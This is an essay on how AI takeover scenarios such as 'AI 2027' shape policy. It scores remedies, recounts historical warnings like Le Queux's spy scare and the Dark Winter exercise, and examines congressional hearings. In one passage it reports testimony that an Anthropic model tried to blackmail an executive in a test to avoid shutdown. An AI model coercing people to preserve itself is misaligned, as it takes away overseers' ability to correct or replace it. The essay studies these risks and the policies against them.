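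A scenario can also assume that political obstacles have already been overcome. One commenter on the project's blog pointed out that every such story makes unstated assumptions about who has the authority to act and who will comply without being forced. A reader, Tóth Csaba, made a similar comment on the announcement of the plan, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). He thought the plan assumed that political leaders would have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. He also asked why a frightened government would negotiate with China but leave superintelligence in private hands, when it could take over the companies.

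### Scoring the remedies

The scores below roughly compare the remedies using Kingdon's criteria for proposals that survive. They are judgements as of December 2026, and "acceptance" covers both the public and elected officials.

| Remedy | Feasibility | Fit with specialists' values | Cost | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Poor outside AI safety | Very high | Some public support, little among officials |
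| Plan A | Low until inspectors can verify it | Mixed | High | Low so far |
| Merging AI companies' computing power, as in the slowdown ending | Medium: a law exists | Poor | High | Low |
| FRONTIER Act | High | Good | Moderate | Bipartisan, but with a dispute over state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Medium | Good | Low unless officials use it | Bipartisan |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | High | Good | Low | Probably good |
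| More money for testing and verification | High | Good | Low | Probably good |

The last row comes from Fist and colleagues, who propose 23 measures and name a body to carry out nearly all of them. They chose measures that would be worth having even if automated AI research proved harmless. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. That is about 0.3 per cent of the $25 billion that Congress approved for missile defence in 2025.

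Kingdon's criteria favour proposals that cause little disruption, so large remedies score badly almost by definition. A high score shows that officials might adopt a measure, but not that the measure would prevent a takeover.

### Matching the danger or passing a law

People who favour large remedies can find support in the plot of *AI 2027*. By October 2027 the government oversees the company and has a written warning from the company's researchers, and the *New York Times* has run a front-page story. The committee still votes to continue because it fears China. More reports and audits would not have removed that fear, but an agreement binding both countries might have.

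The two endings of *AI 2027* begin from the same meeting. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so only two members have to change their minds. Their evidence is circumstantial, and a better test or an independent audit might be enough to persuade them. If *AI 2027* is right about how close such a decision could be, a modest law could matter a great deal.

Some small measures also make a large one possible. Nobody can agree to a verified slowdown until inspectors can tell what a data centre is doing, and Fist and colleagues want the government to start developing the technology for this now. They also propose that American officials use an existing dialogue with China to prepare for verification. Other items on their list work against a slowdown, such as tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which they support to extend the American lead,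 so an official can't assume that every modest AI law is a step towards Plan A.

Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". The hotline is a precedent for this, since it became acceptable only after a crisis. But a persuaded official needs something to do right away, and Plan A offers little that one person can order apart from opening talks.

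Under the definitions used for the four conditions, *AI 2027* has a concrete mechanism for roughly the first half of its chain of events and no actionable remedy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Plan A have clear remedies, but no existing body could enact either one alone. Most of the remedies that do qualify as actionable come from legislators and think tanks. For example, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*, proposed that companies promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks arising from AI-accelerated research. The paper contains no fictional scenario, but its proposal directly addresses the opening steps of *AI 2027*.

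### What legislators ask for

Advocates who brief legislators have published little about the questions they get. ControlAI, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians and that very few were up to date on AI. Legislators like these probably need the basic claim explained before they can judge a 30-step scenario.

The AI Futures Project talks to people in government, but Kokotajlo told readers of its blog that reaching specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority", after being correct and writing clearly for a wide audience. One reader objected that this was an odd ranking for someone who thought there might be only a few years left. Kokotajlo replied that forecasting was his skill and that others would do the advocacy better.

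Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, discusses an October report that AI companies were rehearsing for a major cyberattack within 6 to 12 months and "racing to educate members of Congress". He thinks they are repeating an approach that has failed in cybersecurity policy for thirty years, in which experts treat catastrophe as inevitable and hope that fear of it will push Washington to act. Legislators briefed by an AI company also hear about the remedies that the company prefers.

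At the hearings of June 2025 and September 2026, members repeatedly asked whether restraint would give China the lead. That question is about the remedy, so a more detailed account of how AI might take over would not answer it. Plan A tries to answer it with a deal that would bind both countries. Congress can't bind Chinese laboratories by passing a law, so the sponsors of the July bills have to argue that audits, incident reports and an off switch would delay American companies very little.

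## Warnings that led to a different policy from the one intended

Legislators' questions about China suggest that people who write AI takeover scenarios also face the risk that officials may respond with a different policy from the one intended. This can happen even when the writer is honest and the official is sensible.

### How a response departs from the warning

In the blackout novel imagined earlier, a foreign intelligence agency uses an engineer's stolen password to cut off a city's electricity. Suppose the author wants power companies to disconnect their control systems from the internet. A minister reads the novel and believes a blackout could happen, but his department has no plan for disconnecting the systems. It has a draft bill that would let the police intercept more messages, so he introduces that and mentions blackouts in his speech. He accepts the novel's threat but responds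 with a policy his department had already prepared, much as the government responded to *WarGames* with the NSA's existing plans. Kingdon's theory suggests that this will be common, because departments always have policies prepared before they find a problem to justify them.

Another minister might respond to the novel's villain instead of the weakness the villain exploits. The novelist needed somebody to steal the password and chose a hostile state because it makes a better antagonist than a careless contractor. The minister imposes sanctions on that state, but the control systems stay open to everyone else. This mistake is easy to make with thrillers because the villain drives the plot, while the weakness that worries the author may fill only a few pages.

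Officials can also treat invented detail as intelligence. If a novel's intruders wait a month before acting, a security chief might tell his staff to search for month-old intrusions, even though the novelist chose the delay for suspense. Daniel and Musgrave's account of fiction as synthetic experience helps explain such mistakes, since people don't reliably separate a story's facts from its inventions. A military lawyer at Guantánamo Bay recalled that the television series *24*, whose hero often gets information through torture, had given people there ideas for interrogations.

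A measure that departs from the author's wishes may still be a good one, because novelists can be wrong about remedies. To call it misdirected, you need to know what the author was asking for before the measure appeared, because authors have an incentive to say afterwards that they wanted it all along.

### William Le Queux and the Secret Service Bureau

In March 1906 the *Daily Mail*, Britain's best-selling newspaper, began serialising *The Invasion of 1910*, in which a German army lands in England and reaches London. Its author, William Le Queux, was one of the country's best-paid novelists. He had help from Lord Roberts, a celebrated field marshal who was campaigning for compulsory military training. The story was unusually explicit for warning fiction about the remedy it favoured. *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison, 2025) quotes an instalment in which Londoners under siege regret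 having ignored Roberts' "scheme for universal service".

Some of the detail was there to sell newspapers. Le Queux had spent four months touring the south and east of England to work out the most likely invasion route. The owner of the *Daily Mail* then made him redraw it so that the Germans passed through towns where the paper could sell more copies.

The serial was a huge success, but the government did not adopt universal service. Moran and Johnson's *In the Service of Empire* describes an official inquiry that met 16 times in 1907 and 1908 and concluded that an invasion was not feasible while Britain kept a strong, modern navy. Britain introduced conscription only in 1916, during a war.

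Le Queux had more success with his warnings about spies. In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), he claimed that more than 5,000 German agents were at work in Britain and said the novel rested on "serious facts". To publicise the serial version, the *Weekly News* offered readers £10 for accounts of foreign spies. Alarmed readers sent Le Queux reports of suspicious strangers, and he passed them to Colonel James Edmonds, who ran a small counter-intelligence section at the War Office.

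On 30 March 1909 Edmonds appeared before a government subcommittee on foreign espionage. He admitted that the police had never reported a case of spying to the War Office. According to The Independent, Lord Esher, a member, asked whether he felt "any apprehension regarding the large numbers of German waiters in this country". For the next meeting Edmonds drew up a list of cases. One came from "a well-known novelist" whose car had nearly hit a cyclist in a lane near Portsmouth. The cyclist, who had been looking at a map and making notes, swore in German.

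In July the subcommittee reported that "an extensive system of German espionage exists in this country". Its report led the government to create the Secret Service Bureau, the forerunner of MI5 and MI6, later that year. Historians have since established that there was no such system. Moran and Johnson write that Gustav Steinhauer, the German spymaster, never had more than 20 agents in Britain before the war, all poorly trained.

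#### How much Le Queux contributed

Moran and Johnson call the material from Le Queux and his associates instrumental in persuading the subcommittee, but their figures suggest that his direct share was small. Edmonds reported 76 cases (five from 1907, 47 from 1908 and 24 from the first three months of 1909), and Le Queux supplied five of them.

Other people's inventions also contributed. F. T. Jane, a writer on naval affairs, kidnapped a German in Portsmouth and left him in the Duke of Bedford's animal park. Dozens of letters about suspicious Germans followed, according to a letter in The Independent, apparently from a grandchild of Edmonds. The army also held manoeuvres at Hastings in which imaginary German spies had blown up railway bridges and tunnels (Hiley, 1985, *The Failure of British Counter-Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914*). Richard Haldane, the war secretary, attended them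 less than two weeks before he chaired the subcommittee's first meeting.

Le Queux's indirect influence may have been larger, since people who had read his stories for three years were more likely to suspect that a cyclist with a map was a spy. Nobody knows how many of the other 71 cases began with a reader's suspicion of this kind.

Hiley traces the remedies to an Emergency Powers Bill that predated the letters and that War Office intelligence officers had been advocating since an invasion scare in 1888. By 1907 its supporters believed they could pass it only as "small and independent measures". The espionage subcommittee received a complete draft of a tougher secrets law, which Edmonds supported, and Parliament rushed through a new Official Secrets Act in 1911. The Act allowed a court to convict someone based on his conduct or "known character", without proof of any particular harmful act,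 and allowed a senior police officer to authorise a search in an emergency without going to a magistrate.

Haldane probably didn't believe the stories. In July 1908 he had told Parliament there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large German spy network. In a letter the next year he complained that ridiculous tales of German plots had made people nervous about sending the army overseas, where the government expected to need it. Morrison argues that Haldane changed his position because of the political climate, since he had seen no systematic new evidence. The bureau was certainly a cheap concession, as Vernon Kell, who ran its domestic side, had a staff of two. On this reading, Haldane funded a very small office in response to a scare whose writers wanted every man in the country to be trained.

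The bureau is a clear case of a warning leading to a different policy from the one intended if the warning is taken to be *The Invasion of 1910*, but not if it is taken to be *Spies of the Kaiser*, because Le Queux used that book to call for a professional counter-intelligence service. Officials gave him the service he wanted, to counter a spy network he had imagined. An author can therefore get the policy he wants from a false warning, which should worry governments at least as much as misdirection does. The bureau still proved useful, because Kell and the police rounded up most of Steinhauer's few real agents when war began in 1914.

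### Dark Winter and smallpox vaccination

Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of June 2001, was more careful than anything Le Queux wrote. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president. He and his advisers learned of outbreaks in three states and had only 12 million doses of vaccine. They soon ran short of vaccine, hospitals could not cope, and state and federal officials argued over who was in charge. The organisers drew attention to all three weaknesses.

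The scale of the imagined disaster depended heavily on how many people each patient was assumed to infect. The exercise began with 3,000 infected people and assumed that each patient would infect ten more. After three further rounds of infection, that gives 3,000 × 10³, or 3 million new cases, which matches the organisers' worst projection. A model that federal health researchers published the same year assumed three new infections per patient, which gives 3,000 × 3³, or 81,000, after the same number of rounds. The organisers had based their figure on real European outbreaks, but an official who remembered only "three million cases" would have mistaken the result of a modelling choice for a finding.

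One of the organisers, Randall Larsen, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on biological attack on 20 September 2001, nine days after the 11 September attacks. On 13 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a vaccination plan. It required vaccination for about half a million members of the armed forces and, in its first stage, offered it to close to half a million civilian health workers on a voluntary basis. A later stage would extend the offer to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers.

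The military part went ahead largely as planned. The civilian part began in January 2003 and had reached only about 39,000 people by the end of the year, roughly 8 per cent of the planned half a million. Between January and October the government's monitoring system received 822 reports of adverse events among civilians. One hundred of these were serious, including 85 hospital stays and three deaths. Doctors also found 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining, a problem they had not expected. These reports didn't prove that the vaccine was responsible, but they discouraged volunteers. Many hospitals had already declined to take part. Congress did not set up a compensation scheme for people harmed by the vaccine until April, and by then American troops were in Baghdad and the supposed threat from Iraq had receded.

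Iraq is also one reason to doubt that Dark Winter caused the plan. Officials feared that Saddam Hussein had kept stocks of the smallpox virus and might use them if the United States invaded. They had also learned that the Soviet Union had produced the virus as a weapon, and in autumn 2001 letters containing anthrax spores had killed five people. The government had ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine in 2000, before the exercise. A film of Dark Winter may have made the danger more vivid to Cheney, who reportedly favoured vaccinating widely, but he had many other reasons to worry.

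The exercise may have added to the fear of Iraq. In its final stage, an Iraqi defector blames his government for the attack. The organisers needed a plausible suspect and chose the one officials already had in mind. After the invasion, inspectors found no Iraqi smallpox weapon.

The plan was at most partly misdirected. After September 2001 the government bought enough vaccine for the whole population, which followed the exercise's most obvious lesson. Vaccinating health workers before any attack carried a different balance of risk. The government's vaccine advisers recommended it in June 2002 for no more than about 20,000 people, then raised the figure to about half a million in October so that every large hospital could have a vaccinated team. This was a defensible way to prepare hospitals, but it took up the time of local health departments, which had to put off other work, including preparations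 for other emergencies. An Institute of Medicine committee later criticised the government for never fully explaining why it wanted the programme.

### Vice President Vance and the pause

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance for his podcast. They discussed AI as well as the deportations, tariffs and faith mentioned in RealClearReligion's summary, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read the paper by an earlier guest, Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2027*).

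Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

SE Gyges, a blogger who has criticised *AI 2027* at length, thinks this answer shows that the scenario failed. Gyges argues that readers generally take it as a cautionary tale about competition with China, whatever Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant. The contest with a Chinese company drives the plot, and rewriting the text to be more entertaining gave the thriller more weight than the safety argument. Gyges adds that Chinese AI turns out dangerous in both endings, while American AI has a chance of being safe, which makes safety and an American victory look like the same goal.

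One defender replies that it is remarkable if a single piece of writing gets a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable. Washington had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade, and it usually responds to a new technology by trying to develop it first. Another defender points out that China doesn't stop in either ending, and that the outcome depends on whether the Americans slow down. Gyges answers that officials who think they must choose between pausing and beating China will reject the pause every time.

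Vance's own record supports the view that his support for the AI race predates *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, he told an international summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The scenario can't have given him that belief, but it is harder to say whether it softened it. His answer to Douthat, "I don't know," is milder than the Paris speech, but Douthat had asked about an AI that was already escaping control, which the speech didn't cover.

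Gyges is right that the story didn't answer Vance's main objection. The same worry decides the committee's vote in the race ending, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that decision as a catastrophe. But they didn't recommend a way to pause safely, and in their more hopeful ending the Americans rely on a large lead in computing power. A reader could reasonably conclude that the lead saves them. *AI 2040*, with its verified agreement between the two countries, addresses Vance's objection directly, but it came out fourteen months after the interview.

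No policy has been traced to the exchange, so it is evidence of how one powerful reader interpreted the scenario and nothing more.

### *The Matrix* in Congress

A few weeks later, Raja Krishnamoorthi turned from the subject of runaway AI to China within three sentences. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he showed his clip from *The Matrix* and said it depicted humanity's last fighters against "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this a form of artificial general intelligence. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate the technology, would use it to "surveil and suppress us", and must not succeed.

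The machines in the *Matrix* films have no nationality, and who built them makes no difference to the humans. Krishnamoorthi himself cast China, the subject of his committee, as the villain. That day he and the committee's Republican chairman introduced a bill to stop federal agencies using Chinese and Russian AI models, which would do nothing about an American system that escaped control.

But he kept to the original warning, saying that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe. He also announced that he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to follow human values and obey the law. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, took the clip as a literal warning about a machine uprising and called the hearing the most serious discussion of such AI in the history of Congress. Mowshowitz thought most of the hearing was rhetoric about winning.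 Both descriptions fit the transcript. However, the bill against foreign models was finished, while the safety bill was still only planned.

Research findings also became an argument about China, as the film had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee about the test in which his company's model tried to blackmail an executive, and said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He then said, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." His first recommendation was to strengthen controls on chip exports, and his second was to give the government more capacity to test AI. If an experiment on an American model can be used this way, fiction isn't the main cause of the misdirection. Members had come to a hearing about China, and they and the witnesses fitted their material to that subject.

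Although the hearing was devoted to competition, a few speakers tried to connect the two dangers differently and proposed remedies closer to the warning. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Mark Beall suggested that if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, the United States should consider narrow talks with China about limits that each side could verify.

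### Whether AI stories narrow the choice of policies

Some scholars think the trouble goes beyond individual readers. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about the future of AI. The first is *The Problem*, the case for a halt from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The second is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that technology can solve any material problem and that regulation gets in its way. The third is a statement of research principles from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with inequality and wants marginalised communities to have control over technology.

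Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each of the three presents the future as more or less settled unless people adopt one drastic solution: a worldwide halt, free markets or a redistribution of power. They argue that such stories leave less room for other approaches, such as watching how AI systems perform in use and changing the rules as evidence comes in.

This describes the exchange between Douthat and Vance quite well. They discussed whether to pause or carry on, but neither mentioned independent tests, incident reports or preparations for verifying a deal. Any of these would have been possible in 2025 without giving China a significant advantage.

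The study is limited as evidence about governments, though. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined one text from each camp, and you would expect a manifesto to offer a single solution. They say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers and that they have not tried to explain it. One of their examples also counts against their argument, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which they associate partly with fears of catastrophe, also works on misuse, bias and society's ability to withstand disruption.

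The American record is also awkward for them. They see a fixed view of the future both in Biden's 2023 order, which used the amount of computing power to trigger regulation, and in Trump's talk of a race for dominance. But an election caused the shift from one to the other, which suggests that politicians choose the story that suits their existing policy. In 2026, when many legislators were talking about loss of control, they proposed audits, incident reports, liability and emergency shutdown powers. Congress had been considering a narrower range a year earlier, although the real incidents probably explain most of the change.

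Supporters of a halt would also say that it is sometimes right to narrow the options, just as drivers should stop considering routes that cross a collapsed bridge. Whether this applies to AI depends on evidence about AI, and nobody can settle that by analysing how people write about it.

### Whether a stated remedy prevents misdirection

One prediction drawn from Kingdon's theory was that officials depart from a warning more often when its author names no remedy. Le Queux's two books offer a small test, because both named a remedy and the author, the country and most of the officials were the same. The government rejected universal service, which was expensive, unpopular with Liberals and contrary to its plans for the army. It accepted a counter-intelligence service, which cost little and already had an advocate inside the War Office. Naming a remedy was evidently not enough, and in the case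 where it seemed to work, officials had been seeking something similar for two decades.

Stating a remedy at least gives other people a standard for judging what the government did. Roberts could point out that a tiny intelligence bureau was not the universal service he had asked for. *AI 2027* made no recommendation, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues could not have said that Vance had ignored one.

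Scenario authors might do better to work out which wrong measure officials are most likely to adopt and address it in the text. Showing that measure fail may not be enough. *AI 2027* shows the race ending in human extinction, yet Vance still worried most about falling behind. They would also have to answer the objection that makes the measure attractive, which in this case means explaining what happens if China carries on.

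Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving congressional staff one of three versions of the same AI takeover scenario: one with no remedy, one with a remedy, and one with a remedy and an answer to the question about China. They could then ask each reader an open-ended question about what the government should do next. If staff who read the third version proposed export controls and faster development as often as the others did, there would be little reason to think better writing could prevent the misdirection.
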